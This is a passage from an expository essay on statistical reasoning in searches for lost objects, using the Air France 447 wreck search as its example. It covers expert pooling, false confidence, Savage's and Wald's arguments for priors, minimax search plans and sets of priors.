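The published Air France figures allow a rough version of that estimate. The team's inputs gave a probability of 0.16 that both beacons had failed. The underwater searches together would have missed the wreck with probability 0.71 if the beacons were dead, and 0.42 overall. The updated probability of dead beacons is therefore 0.16 × 0.71 / 0.42, or about 0.27, which is the weight the map for dead beacons should have had on the team's own numbers. For location alone, a joint distribution would largely have reproduced the team's other map, since the factor of 0.23 already averages over working and dead beacons. The joint distribution was the better method, but it would not have ranked the true position as high as the map for dead beacons did.

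Keeping track of the beacon state matters more when several searches depend on it. If the hydrophones pass through zone A twice, they miss the wreck there with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1², which is about 0.21. Squaring the failure probability for one pass, 0.28, gives only 0.08, because it treats the beacons as having a new chance of surviving before each pass. Stone and colleagues describe applying their factor of 0.23 for each path within range of a particle. Taken literally, this means they made the same mistake by multiplying by 0.23 twice wherever two tow lines covered the same point.

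### Pooling the opinions of several experts

An analyst with maps from several experts must again choose between averaging and multiplying. A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. A *logarithmic pool* raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results and rescales:

pooled probability of cell j ∝ p₁(j)^w₁ × p₂(j)^w₂ × …

The weights sum to one. If every weight is one instead, the formula gives the plain product.

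In the next table, the two sources from the three-cell example are experts with equal weights, and a ship searches cell 1 with a detection probability of 0.8 and finds nothing. The analyst can pool the two maps and then update the result, or update each map and then pool them.

| Rule | Pooled map before the search | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.08, 0.53, 0.39 | 0.09, 0.55, 0.36 |
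| Logarithmic | 0.26, 0.47, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.60, 0.33 | 0.07, 0.60, 0.33 |
| Product | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19 | 0.05, 0.73, 0.23 | 0.01, 0.75, 0.24 |

Only the logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the analyst pools the experts' priors before or after updating on the failed search. Statisticians call such a rule *externally Bayesian*, and *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that logarithmic pooling has this property when the weights sum to one. The product fails because updating first counts the failed search once for each expert. The linear pool fails because its weights stay fixed. The two orders agree if the analyst also updates the weights, here from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.39 and 0.61, which treats the experts' priors as competing scenarios, one of which is correct.

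Logarithmic pooling has a defect of its own. If an analyst merges cells 1 and 2 into one large cell before pooling, the probability of cell 3 changes from 0.26 to 0.25, so the result depends on how the analyst draws the grid. A linear pool gives cell 3 a probability of 0.30 either way. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can be externally Bayesian and also pass this merging test. (The trivial exception is to adopt one expert's map and ignore the rest.)

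Genest and Zidek (1986) wrote the first comprehensive mathematical treatment of these rules, as Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) note in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. Researchers had proposed properties that a good rule should have and proved which rules had them. With more than two outcomes, for example, linear pooling is the only rule that keeps any probability all the experts agree on and makes the pooled probability of an outcome depend only on their probabilities for that outcome. Genest and Zidek, like the statistician Dennis Lindley, doubted that such properties could determine which rule to use, since a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and need not behave as one person's probabilities should.

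The choice of rule depends on how much the experts' information overlaps, just as it did for the two drift models. The externally Bayesian test assumes that every expert learns of the failed search. But if only one expert has seen a radar record, a logarithmic pool with weights of one half counts that record at half strength, because it takes the square root of the record's likelihood. Franz Dietrich and Christian List therefore proposed a different test, in which one expert updates on private evidence and the others don't. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) explains that multiplication passes this test but fails the externally Bayesian one.

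A logarithmic pool also works better when experts differ in degree than when they believe different accounts of what happened. One expert might place the wreck 30 miles north of a point and another 30 miles south, each with a bell-shaped error of 10 miles. The logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centred on the point, which both experts consider very unlikely, while the linear pool keeps two peaks. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that one expert's very low probability also counts for much more in a logarithmic pool. With only two possible locations, if one expert gives a location 0.001 and the other gives it 0.5, the linear pool gives 0.25 and the logarithmic pool 0.03. This extra weight helps if the sceptical expert knows something but is dangerous if that expert is merely overconfident.

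In principle, Bayes' rule replaces all these formulas. The analyst would treat each expert's map as data and ask, for each possible location of the wreck, how likely the expert would be to draw that map if the wreck were there. Neyman and Roughgarden call this approach natural but hard to apply, and computationally intractable in general. It requires a model of how the experts' errors depend on one another, which analysts seldom have.

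### Monte Carlo simulation and its fixed settings

Few of the distributions in a search have a simple formula, so analysts usually combine uncertainties by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, runs the physical model with those values and records the resulting location. After many thousands of runs, the spread of locations shows the combined effect of the inputs that varied.

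More runs reduce only the error from random sampling. With 75,000 draws, the estimate for a cell whose probability is 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.0004, which is too small to matter in planning a search. But if every run uses the same wrong setting, adding runs will not correct the resulting error.

The drift calculation for Flight 447 shows how much can depend on the assumed correlation between errors. Stone and colleagues gave each simulated particle random current errors, typically 0.22 knots, and assumed that the correlation between them halved with every hour. Such errors mostly cancel, so in a uniform current they displace a body by only about 4 nautical miles along each axis after five days, whereas a constant error of the same size would displace it by 26. The oceanographers' models had misplaced drifting objects by 19 to 54 nautical miles over the same period, so much of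 the real error was probably persistent. The simulated distribution was still wide because the areas where ships recovered bodies added to its spread, but its width depended on fixed settings. Stone wrote of "uncertainties in the uncertainties". The team had used the oceanographers' preferred currents, although other choices were reasonable, and had to supply the random errors itself because the current estimates came without any.

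The remedy is to draw the uncertain setting at random too. At the start of each run, the computer can pick one of several models of the current, or an error that stays constant, so that some runs are wrong in the same direction throughout.

Fixing the scenario weights, by contrast, doesn't make the map too narrow, because a mixture depends only on the average weight. An analyst who thinks a weight is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5 gets the same map as one who fixes it at 0.35. But fixing the weights hides how much the plan depends on them, and the planner can find that out only by rerunning the calculation with other weights.

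### False confidence

A Bayesian calculation can mislead even when the arithmetic and the assumed sizes of the measurement errors are correct. The strongest theoretical example comes from satellite tracking. Analysts compute the probability that two objects will collide by estimating their relative position at closest approach, centring a bell-shaped error distribution on that estimate, and adding up the probability inside a circle whose radius is the combined size of the objects.

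Suppose two objects have a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss distance of 200 metres. If the standard error of the estimate is 20 metres, the computed probability of collision is practically zero, as it should be. The probability peaks at 0.0009 when the standard error is 141 metres. Beyond that point, worse data make the encounter look safer, because a wider distribution puts less of its probability into the 10-metre circle that represents a collision. With a standard error of 1,000 metres, the probability is only 0.00005, which is below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for dismissing an encounter. Analysts call this effect probability dilution.

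Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated the worst case, in which the two objects are heading for each other's centres. With a radius of 10 metres and an error of 100 metres, the computed collision probability cannot exceed 0.005, even when the estimated miss distance is zero. It fell below 1 in 10,000 in 2% of 10,000 simulated predictions, so an operator using that threshold would have dismissed those cases even though the objects were certain to collide.

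Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, showed that the problem is general. For any method that turns data into a probability distribution over a continuous unknown, and for any chosen degree of belief, say 0.99, and frequency, say 95%, there is a false statement to which the method will give a probability of at least 0.99 in at least 95% of repetitions. One such statement is that the unknown lies outside a small ball around its true value. If the ball is small enough, the posterior will almost always put less than 0.01 inside it, and so more than 0.99 on the false statement. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) explains that the false statement consists of many small possibilities, none of which the data have fully ruled out, and that their probabilities add up to a large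 number.

False confidence arises for statements that people care about. In the satellite problem, the size of the objects determines the small circle, so it was not chosen to make Bayesian methods look bad. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) does grant that the false confidence theorem is trivial in one sense, since any continuous distribution gives probability one to the false statement that the unknown does not have exactly its true value.

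Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, trace the trouble to a flat prior on position, which favours large distances over small ones. In one example, a collision occurs at distances below 2.00 and the true distance is 1.99, but the trackers estimate 5.00 with a standard error of 2.50. The Bayesian 90% interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57, which excludes every collision distance, including the true one. The classical 90% confidence interval runs from 0 to 8.63. Another default prior may not help, since *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) found small collision probabilities from poor data under two such priors.

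Bayesians can answer that a low probability is often correct. The simulations fix the satellites on a collision course and vary only the measurements, but an operator faces many encounters, most of them harmless. When the data are too poor to distinguish them, the best estimate for each is the low rate at which such encounters end in collision. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) make this argument precise in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*. If the prior matches the process that generates the true values, posterior regions contain the truth at their stated rate over repeated draws of both truth and data. On this view, the theorem shows what happens when the prior is wrong, because fixing the truth is equivalent to drawing it from a distribution concentrated on a single point.

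This defence works only for someone with reason to trust the prior. Liu and colleagues add that analysts can seldom check it and often choose a default for convenience. They recommend adjusting Bayesian regions until they cover the true value at the stated rate, whatever that value is. This guarantee then holds under any prior, provided the model of the data is right. The standard collision calculation has an unexamined prior, which Carpenter and colleagues show is uniform over an infinite plane. Restricting it to the region that operators screen usually changes the answer very little. Carpenter and colleagues also tried to estimate a prior from past encounters, but got surprisingly small distances, perhaps because of numerical problems. The Bayesian defence needs the sum of many computed probabilities to match the long-run number of collisions, but in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk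 Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn that it may not.

The practical objection to classical alternatives is the number of alarms. In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) used NASA data on 76,225 real encounters to compare the computed probability with a p-value for the hypothesis that the objects will collide. The p-value stays high when the data are too poor to rule out a collision, and they prove that it is never below the computed probability. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the computed probability flagged 315 encounters and the p-value flagged 11,576. None of the encounters in the data was a collision. Raising the p-value's threshold to 0.1 reduced its alarms to 5,246, but it then missed 79 of the 315 encounters that the computed probability had flagged. Carpenter and colleagues found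 that the p-value was better at separating hits from close misses, though in artificial data where half the encounters were hits. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, written for NASA, Hejduk, Snow and Newman accept that dilution can create a false sense of safety, but conclude that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others when deciding whether to move a satellite.

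Some statisticians would give up additive probability. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) reviews an approach in which the possibility of a set is the highest possibility of any of its members, so many small values can't add up to a large one. This is a drawback for a search planner, because the search equation is a sum over cells and possibilities can't be summed that way.

A satellite operator can choose to do nothing, but a planner looking for a wreck has to send the ship somewhere and only needs to know which cells are better than others. Poor data that lower the probability of every small cell alike don't change that ranking. The danger returns when somebody uses a threshold to rule out an area or end a search. The uniform scenario for Flight 447 gave each square kilometre of the circle a probability of 0.00006. A satellite operator would dismiss an encounter with that probability,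 but in the search it was not evidence against any particular square kilometre.

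## Whether a search plan can do without a prior

All the calculations so far start from a prior. A searcher who distrusts priors might choose a plan without stating one. Bayesians answer that choosing a plan commits the searcher to a prior, and they support this with an argument about bets, a set of axioms about preferences and a theorem about decision rules. Each depends on its own assumptions, some of which a searcher can reasonably reject.

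### The betting argument

Ramsey and de Finetti measured a degree of belief by the price a person would accept for a bet. Someone who believes to degree 0.6 that the wreck is in cell 1 would pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it is there and nothing otherwise, and would also sell the ticket at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example, adapted here to the wreck, of beliefs that break the rules of probability. An analyst believes to degree 0.51 that the wreck is in cell 1 and to degree 0.51 that it is not. The analyst will pay $1.02 for the two tickets, exactly one of which will return $1, and so loses two cents wherever the wreck lies. With degrees of 0.45 and 0.45, the analyst would sell both tickets for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person can avoid every Dutch book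 only if their prices obey the rules of probability.

Besides a dislike of losing money, the Dutch book argument needs two premises about prices, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets out. The first is that a person with degree of belief p ought to pay p times the stake for a bet. The second, the Package Principle, is that the right price for several bets together is the sum of their separate prices. The Package Principle can fail when the stakes are large, because losing both of two bets might ruin somebody who could afford to lose either one.

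A more important assumption for searchers is that a person would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. An analyst who would pay up to 40 cents for the ticket on cell 1, but would not sell it for less than 60, has no single probability for that cell. Nobody can use the two tickets to guarantee this analyst a loss, provided the analyst is equally cautious about the opposite bet.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument proves only that a searcher's probabilities must be coherent with one another. Assigning probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two cells is as coherent as assigning 0.1 and 0.9. The argument also has little force against a searcher who refuses to bet, since a search at sea does not require betting. To persuade that searcher, Bayesians need an argument that starts from choices between search plans.

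### Savage's axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person with consistent preferences between gambles of known probability acts as if maximizing an average of utilities, which are numbers for how much the person values each outcome. Leonard Savage later derived the probabilities as well as the utilities from preferences alone in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains.

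In Savage's theory an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. A search plan is roughly an act of this kind, since its result depends on where the wreck is. The main axioms, put in terms of searches, are these:

- The searcher can rank any two plans, and the rankings are transitive.
- If two plans would have the same result when the wreck is in cell 3, what that result is does not affect the choice between them. This is the sure-thing principle.
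- The searcher ranks outcomes in the same way wherever the wreck is.
- Whether the searcher would rather bet on cell 1 or on cell 2 does not depend on the size of the prize.

Savage proved that anyone who satisfies the axioms and some technical conditions ranks acts as if by their expected utility, calculated with a single set of probabilities.

The proof also needs a very rich set of acts, including, for every outcome, an act that produces it in every state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu call this assumption highly counterintuitive in the abstract of a 2018 paper, reproduced by Phenomenological Reviews. In the search for the fisherman John Aldridge, it would require an act that brings him home alive even in the states where he drowned before anyone missed him. But Gaifman and Liu obtained essentially Savage's result with only two such constant acts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of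 Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, so the problem is less serious than it looks. A search for a wreck has two obvious outcomes, found and not found.

Completeness is harder to accept. A director with two plans and little evidence may neither prefer one plan nor be indifferent between them. An extra hour of ship time for one plan might not decide the choice, as it would if the director were indifferent. The director still has to choose, but choosing one plan does not supply the complete and consistent ranking of every possible act that Savage needs.

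### Wald's theorem

Abraham Wald reached a related conclusion without assuming that anyone has beliefs or preferences over bets. He judged a decision rule by its *risk*, the expected loss in each possible state of the world. A classical statistician can accept this measure because it is a long-run average. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. A *Bayes rule* has the lowest average risk when the states are weighted by some prior.

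*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews when admissible rules and Bayes rules coincide. If there are finitely many states and losses are finite, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule. Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive probability.

Every admissible plan is best under some prior, and the case of two cells shows why. The planner can plot each plan as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities of failure if the wreck is in cell 1 and if it is in cell 2. If the planner may also choose between plans at random, the points fill a region without dents. An admissible plan lies on the lower left edge of this region, because any point below it or to its left would be a better plan. A straight line can touch the region at that point without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives the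 prior odds under which the plan is best.

The theorem rules out some plans that look harmless. When the prior is known, a ship minimizes its expected search time by always searching the cell where the next look has the highest chance of finding the wreck per unit of time (Lidbetter, 2025, *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*). Suppose there are two cells, and a day's search of the cell containing the wreck finds it with probability 0.5. A captain searches them in the order 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. Starting in cell 2 is right only if its prior probability is at least that of cell 1. By the fourth day, two searches of cell 1 and one of cell 2 have failed, so searching cell 1 again is right only if its prior probability was at least twice that of cell 2. No prior satisfies both conditions.

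The order 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 dominates the captain's. Both orders give each cell three days, so they are equally likely to succeed by the end of the sixth day. If the wreck is in cell 2, both take an expected 3.25 days of searching within the six. If it is in cell 1, the captain's order takes 3 days and the other 2.875. A classical statistician has as much reason as a Bayesian to reject the captain's order. (If the captain learned something new along the way, such as the position of an oil slick, the argument does not apply.)

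De Finetti (1974), in *Bayesianism*, also warned that two admissible decisions made separately can be inadmissible as a pair if they rest on incompatible opinions. Suppose ship A detects the wreck with probability 0.8 in cell 1 and 0.5 in cell 2, while ship B does so with probability 0.5 in cell 1 and 0.8 in cell 2. Captain A searches cell 2 because he thinks the wreck is probably there, and captain B searches cell 1 for the same reason. Each choice is best for some prior, but together they find the wreck with probability 0.5 wherever it is. If the ships exchanged places, the probability would be 0.8 in either cell. This is a practical reason for ships in a joint search to use one shared probability map.

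The close link between admissible and Bayes rules weakens when there are infinitely many states. Duanmu and Roy list versions of the theorem that restore the link under further conditions, typically that the set of states is closed and bounded and that risk varies continuously with the state. Without these conditions, an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayes rules. The standard example is estimating an unknown position on a line by averaging several measurements with bell-shaped errors. The average is admissible, but it is not the Bayes rule for any genuine prior, only the limit of Bayes rules whose priors become ever wider. Some limits of Bayes rules are inadmissible, as Charles Stein showed for the corresponding problem in several dimensions.

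These exceptions hardly help a searcher who wants to avoid priors. A planner divides a bounded area into a finite number of cells, so the simplest form of the theorem applies. The theorem would be harder to apply on a continuous map, because the risk jumps at the edge of a swept strip.

De Finetti quotes the statistician Jerome Cornfield, who concluded that preferring an admissible rule is "formally identical" to assigning the prior for which it is best. The equivalence is only formal, because Wald's theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists but does not require the person who chose the rule to believe that prior.

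### The prior implied by a search plan

In the search equation, the implied prior can be calculated. Suppose the probability of finding the wreck in cell j after z(j) days is 1 − e^(−a(j)z(j)), if it is there. The constant a(j) measures how quickly the search works in that cell. A little more time in cell j then raises the overall probability of success at the rate

p(j) × a(j) × e^(−a(j)z(j))

Hong describes this as the rate of return on further effort. In an optimal plan, it must have the same value, λ, in every cell that the ship searches. If one cell had a higher rate than another, the planner could improve the plan by moving some time to it. Solving for the prior gives

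p(j) = λ × e^(a(j)z(j)) / a(j)

and the planner sets λ so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose there are two cells, a is 0.5 per day in each, and the captain spends three days in cell 1 and one day in cell 2. The implied prior is proportional to e^1.5 = 4.48 for cell 1 and e^0.5 = 1.65 for cell 2, so the probability for cell 1 is 4.48/6.13, or 73%.

The formula doesn't fix the probabilities exactly when some cells get no effort, because the plan implies only that such a cell's initial rate of return was at most λ. If there is also a third cell that the captain never searches, its implied probability can be anything from zero to 14%, and cell 1's can be anything from 63% to 73%.

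The result also depends on the detection function. If a were 1 per day in both cells, the same plan of three days in cell 1 and one day in cell 2 would imply a probability of 88% for cell 1. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended the theory to other functions because the exponential one, though fairly realistic in many military uses, had drawbacks elsewhere. If one complete sweep of a cell is certain to find the wreck if it is there, the plan implies only a ranking, not percentages, because Lidbetter's rule is to search cells in order of probability divided by sweeping time.

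The probabilities implied by a plan also depend on the captain's aims. Suppose finding the wreck in cell 1 would be worth twice as much because the water there is shallow enough for salvage. The same plan is then best for someone who gives cell 1 a probability of 58%. The plan determines only the product of probability and value. Savage's axioms separate the two by requiring that the value of an outcome not depend on where the wreck is. A search for survivors will often violate this requirement, since finding them in cold water may be too late.

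A more basic difficulty is that, for any division of the available days, the formula produces a prior under which that division is optimal, even if the captain chose it by rolling dice. Within this model, every captain who uses all the time available therefore "acts as if he had a prior." This claim restricts a captain's choices only when one set of probabilities has to explain several decisions, such as the order of the searches or the positions of two ships.

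An implied prior also does not reveal what a person believes. The captain may have spent three days in cell 1 because a storm kept the ship out of cell 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Savage's theorem does not exclude other formulas that would represent the same preferences and might describe the person's thinking better. The encyclopedia still regards beliefs and desires as the best explanation of preferences that fit the theory so well. That explanation is more persuasive for a person with many consistent preferences than for a captain who has produced one schedule.

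Priors are therefore unavoidable, but only in the limited sense that choosing a search plan implies one. This gives the captain a reason to ask whether the implied figure of 73% is credible.

### Minimax search and its cost

A more constructive classical answer is to choose the plan that does best in the worst case. This *minimax plan* needs a detection function but no prior. The worst case for any plan is that the wreck lies in the cell where the search is least likely to detect it. The planner maximizes this minimum probability by making detection equally likely wherever the wreck is, so a(j)z(j) must be the same in every cell and the time spent in each must be proportional to 1/a(j). Spending more time in one cell would leave less for another and lower the minimum.

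Nakai (1988), in *Search Models with Continuous Effort Under Various Criteria*, derived this plan as the solution of a game in which one player hides in a cell and the other divides a fixed amount of effort among the cells. With total effort E, the searcher fails with probability

e^(−E / (1/a(1) + 1/a(2) + … + 1/a(n)))

wherever the hider is. The hider's best strategy is to choose each cell with a probability proportional to 1/a(j), which makes the rate of return equal everywhere at the start and leaves the searcher no good place to begin.

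The formula for the implied prior gives the same probabilities. When a(j)z(j) is constant, p(j) is proportional to 1/a(j), so a minimax searcher acts as if the object is most likely to be where it is hardest to find. Suppose there are two cells, one of flat seabed where a is 0.5 a day and one of mountains where a is 0.25 a day. The implied prior is then one third for the flat cell and two thirds for the mountainous one. A new sonar that worked equally well over both would change the implied prior to one half each.

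That makes sense against a submarine whose commander knows the searcher's equipment. But nobody picks an airliner's crash site to evade a search, so better sonar is no evidence about where the plane fell. The minimax prior is therefore absurd as a description of belief about a wreck, but a classical statistician need not treat it as a belief. The plan is justified by its guarantee, which holds wherever the wreck lies within the search area, as long as the detection function is right.

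The minimax guarantee means accepting a lower chance of finding the wreck in the place an analyst thinks most likely. Suppose there are ten equal cells, ten days are available and a is 0.5 per day. The minimax plan is to spend one day in each cell, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.39 of finding the wreck, wherever it is. An analyst who gives one cell a probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05 would spend 5.3 days in the favoured cell and about half a day in each of the others. The probability of finding the wreck is then 0.93 if it is in the favoured cell and 0.23 if it is elsewhere.

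If q is the true probability of the favoured cell, the analyst's plan is better when

0.93q + 0.23(1 − q) > 0.39

which holds when q is above about 0.23. A classical statistician can interpret q as a frequency over many searches. If the cells that analysts rate at 0.55 hold the object more than 23% of the time, planning by their judgment beats the minimax plan on average. The analysts can be badly overconfident and still be useful. If their stated 0.55 is accurate, their plan succeeds with probability 0.61 instead of 0.39. If their favourite is no better than a random cell, q is 0.1 and the probability falls to 0.30.

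The difference shrinks with more search effort. With 50 days instead of ten, the minimax plan succeeds with probability 0.92, and the analyst's plan, if the judgment is accurate, with probability 0.95. Priors matter most in searches that can cover only a small part of the area well.

A minimax planner must also decide where the search area ends. Adding ten more cells to the map leaves half a day for each cell and lowers the guaranteed probability from 0.39 to 0.22. Leaving those cells out has the same effect as giving them a prior of zero. Good evidence supported the 40-nautical-mile circle for Air France 447, but when the limit is a matter of judgment, a minimax plan still depends on that judgment.

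Minimax planning can also require the searcher to decide at random. Suppose a target is in one of ten cells, each cell takes a day to search, and a search of the right cell is certain to succeed. Any fixed order leaves some cell until the tenth day. In a simple remedy that Lidbetter describes, the searcher arranges the cells in a circle, picks a starting cell at random and continues clockwise. The expected time is then 5.5 days wherever the target is. A Bayesian who gives the cells equal probabilities also expects to take 5.5 days, but can use any order and so does not need to randomize.

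A search director may find it hard to tell a family that a random draw decided where the ship went. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023), in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*, therefore looked for cases in which one fixed search sequence achieves the minimax value. They found several, and several others in which no such sequence exists. They point out that a fixed sequence also spares searchers from second-guessing a random choice that turns out badly.

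### Priors fixed by rule

Another way to avoid personal judgment is to accept that a plan needs a prior but choose it by a formal rule. However, a rule can produce different priors from different descriptions of the same ignorance, as with the two ways of spreading probability evenly over a circle. The choice would have mattered for Air France 447, whose wreck lay 6.5 nautical miles from the centre of the circle. At that distance, a rule that makes all distances equally probable gives about three times the probability density of a rule that makes equal areas equally probable. An analyst who chose the distance rule would have favoured the centre without using any data from past accidents.

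The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to settle such questions by asking which changes to a problem should make no difference. If no point in the sea is special, sliding the map in any direction should not matter, and only a prior uniform over area meets this condition. But the last known position of an aircraft is special. If the analyst instead requires that the answer not depend on the scale of the map, the aircraft must be as likely to be between 5 and 10 miles from that position as between 10 and 20, and so on for every doubling of distance. This rule needs a minimum distance, because otherwise the probabilities near the centre add up to infinity. With a minimum of 1 mile, the rule gives an 81% chance that an aircraft in the 40-mile circle is within 20 miles of the centre, while the area rule gives 25%. To choose between these figures, the analyst has to know something about how aircraft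 are lost.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior whichever quantity the analyst uses to describe the unknown. The prior's density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, so it gives more weight to values that the data can distinguish sharply from their neighbours. As a discussion in *vague priors are informative* (2012) explains, a very broad prior on a quantity is a different assumption from an equally broad prior on its square, and Jeffreys's rule removes this discrepancy. The discussion also notes that even such a prior begins from an assumption.

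Jeffreys's rule can produce a strange prior in a search. If an instrument estimates an aircraft's position with a standard error of 1 kilometre in one region and 2 kilometres in another, the rule gives the first region four times as much prior probability per square kilometre. Like the minimax prior, this prior depends on the equipment, but it puts more probability on places that are easy to measure, while the minimax prior puts more on places that are hard to search.

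*Far from Asymptopia* (2022) identifies a related problem in models with many unknowns. Some combinations of these unknowns have effects too small for the measurements to reveal. Jeffreys's prior still depends strongly on the range of these effects, which can bias the result. The paper proposes a prior that in effect ignores such combinations. A drift model has them if it includes many details of wind and current that barely alter where debris ends up.

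James Berger, in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2006), defended rule-based priors on practical grounds. Analysts seldom have time to elicit a careful judgment about every unknown in a large model, and such priors often lead to methods with good long-run performance. The defence is strongest when the data are plentiful enough to outweigh the prior, or when the unknown is a minor part of the model. Neither condition holds at the start of a search for a wreck, when the search has produced no data and the wreck's location is the main unknown.

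Some Bayesians have criticized these rules as strongly as classical statisticians have. De Finetti held that Bayesian techniques used as formal devices deserve no more trust than any other statistical tool. He thought that a prior is justified by being somebody's actual opinion, and that choosing one for mathematical convenience makes the conclusion arbitrary.

There is also reason to doubt that agreement reached by following a rule should count as objective. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describes two people who both guess that a room is 10 metres wide. If they stretch a measuring tape across the floor, each can expect ten strangers to give the same answer. Without the tape, neither would expect that, even though they agree. Two analysts who have both learned the area rule are more like the people without the tape, because they have no reason to expect that someone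 with different training would agree with them.

Philip Stark makes a more general objection in *Constraints versus Priors* (2015). Scientists often know only that a quantity lies within certain limits, and they represent this by a uniform prior between the limits. Stark argues that such a prior contains much more information than the limits do, especially when there are several unknowns.

Suppose an analyst knows only that the error in each of five days' drift is between −10 and +10 kilometres along some axis. The total error can then be anything from −50 to +50 kilometres. If the analyst gives each day's error an independent uniform prior, the total has a standard deviation of only 13 kilometres, and the probability that it exceeds 40 kilometres in either direction is about 0.0005. This low probability follows from the assumption that the errors are independent, which the limits do not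 imply and which was doubtful for the currents around Flight 447. Classical methods can use the limits without assuming a distribution within them, and Stark recommends these methods when nobody has good grounds for the prior.

A search planner can use a bound on the location to rule out some cells, but not to rank those that remain. The planner then has to rank them in some other way or fall back on the minimax plan.

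### Sets of priors

A searcher can also use several priors at once, an option between a single prior and a bare constraint. *Decision Theory*, an introduction by the philosopher Richard Bradley, uses the term "ambiguity" for a decision maker's partial ignorance of the relevant probabilities. Someone in this position might put the probability of cell 1 between 0.15 and 0.55 but find any single figure arbitrary.

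The best-known argument that such a person can be reasonable comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 challenged Savage's axioms with thought experiments. In one experiment, the first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the bet is on red or on black. If they were relying on a single probability for each color, they would have to think that red and black were each less than 50% likely to be drawn from the second urn, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

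Many economists accept that people choose in this way but consider it irrational. Gilboa disputes that rationality requires a single prior. He proposes that a decision is irrational for a person if an analysis of it that adds no new facts would embarrass that person. By this test, changing a choice only because somebody has reworded it is probably irrational, since people seldom defend this once they notice it. Playing chess imperfectly is not irrational, since nobody can work out perfect play. Whether a rational searcher must follow Savage's axioms is then partly an empirical question. The captain who searched in the order 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 would presumably be embarrassed to see the better order, but a director who declines to choose between 0.15 and 0.55 may not be embarrassed.

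Peter Walley developed the idea into a systematic theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). He allowed a person's highest buying price for a bet to be lower than their lowest selling price, and showed that such prices can avoid sure loss. These prices correspond to a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The betting argument therefore supports using at least one prior but does not show that there must be exactly one.

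A set of priors can determine part of a search plan. In the ten-cell example, suppose the probability of cell 1 is between 0.15 and 0.55 and the other nine cells share the rest equally. Cell 1 is then the most likely cell under every prior in the set, so every optimal plan starts there. The ship should begin searching the other cells after 0.9 days if the probability of cell 1 is 0.15, and after 4.8 days if it is 0.55. The choice among these priors therefore doesn't affect the plan for the first 0.9 days, and the analysts can use that time to look for better evidence.

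After that, the set no longer determines what to do. One rule, which Gilboa developed with David Schmeidler, is to choose the plan with the best worst-case expected result across the priors in the set. Because cell 1 is the most likely, the prior of 0.15 is the least favourable, and the cautious plan is optimal for that prior. The table compares this plan with the two earlier ones.

| Plan | Days in cell 1 | Days in each other cell | Probability of success if cell 1 has 0.15 | Probability of success if cell 1 has 0.55 |
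|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax over all locations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Cautious plan for the set | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Optimal for 0.55 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The cautious plan does a little better than minimax even under the least favourable prior, and clearly better under the other. It gives up 0.12 in probability of success if 0.55 is right, and gains 0.07 if 0.15 is right. It chooses the same days as a person with a single prior of 0.15 would. So in this example the as-if argument still applies to the rule, though the rule does explain why a searcher might act on 0.15 without believing it.

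A more permissive rule, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any plan that is optimal for at least one prior in the set. The director may then spend anything from 1.8 to 5.3 days in cell 1 and can choose within that range on other grounds, such as weather or crew safety. This avoids false precision, but it gives no reason to prefer one acceptable plan to another when they are equal on those grounds.

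A set of priors is meant to answer the complaint that a single prior is subjective, but somebody still has to choose the set's limits, here 0.15 and 0.55. A lower limit of 0.10 would have changed the cautious plan to one day in every cell. A wider set is less likely to exclude the right prior, but it leaves more of the search undecided. An analyst can at least report which steps of the plan are the same for every prior in the set, so that the director knows which steps depend on the choice of prior.

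## Sparse data, the classical objection and the exchange over Air France 447

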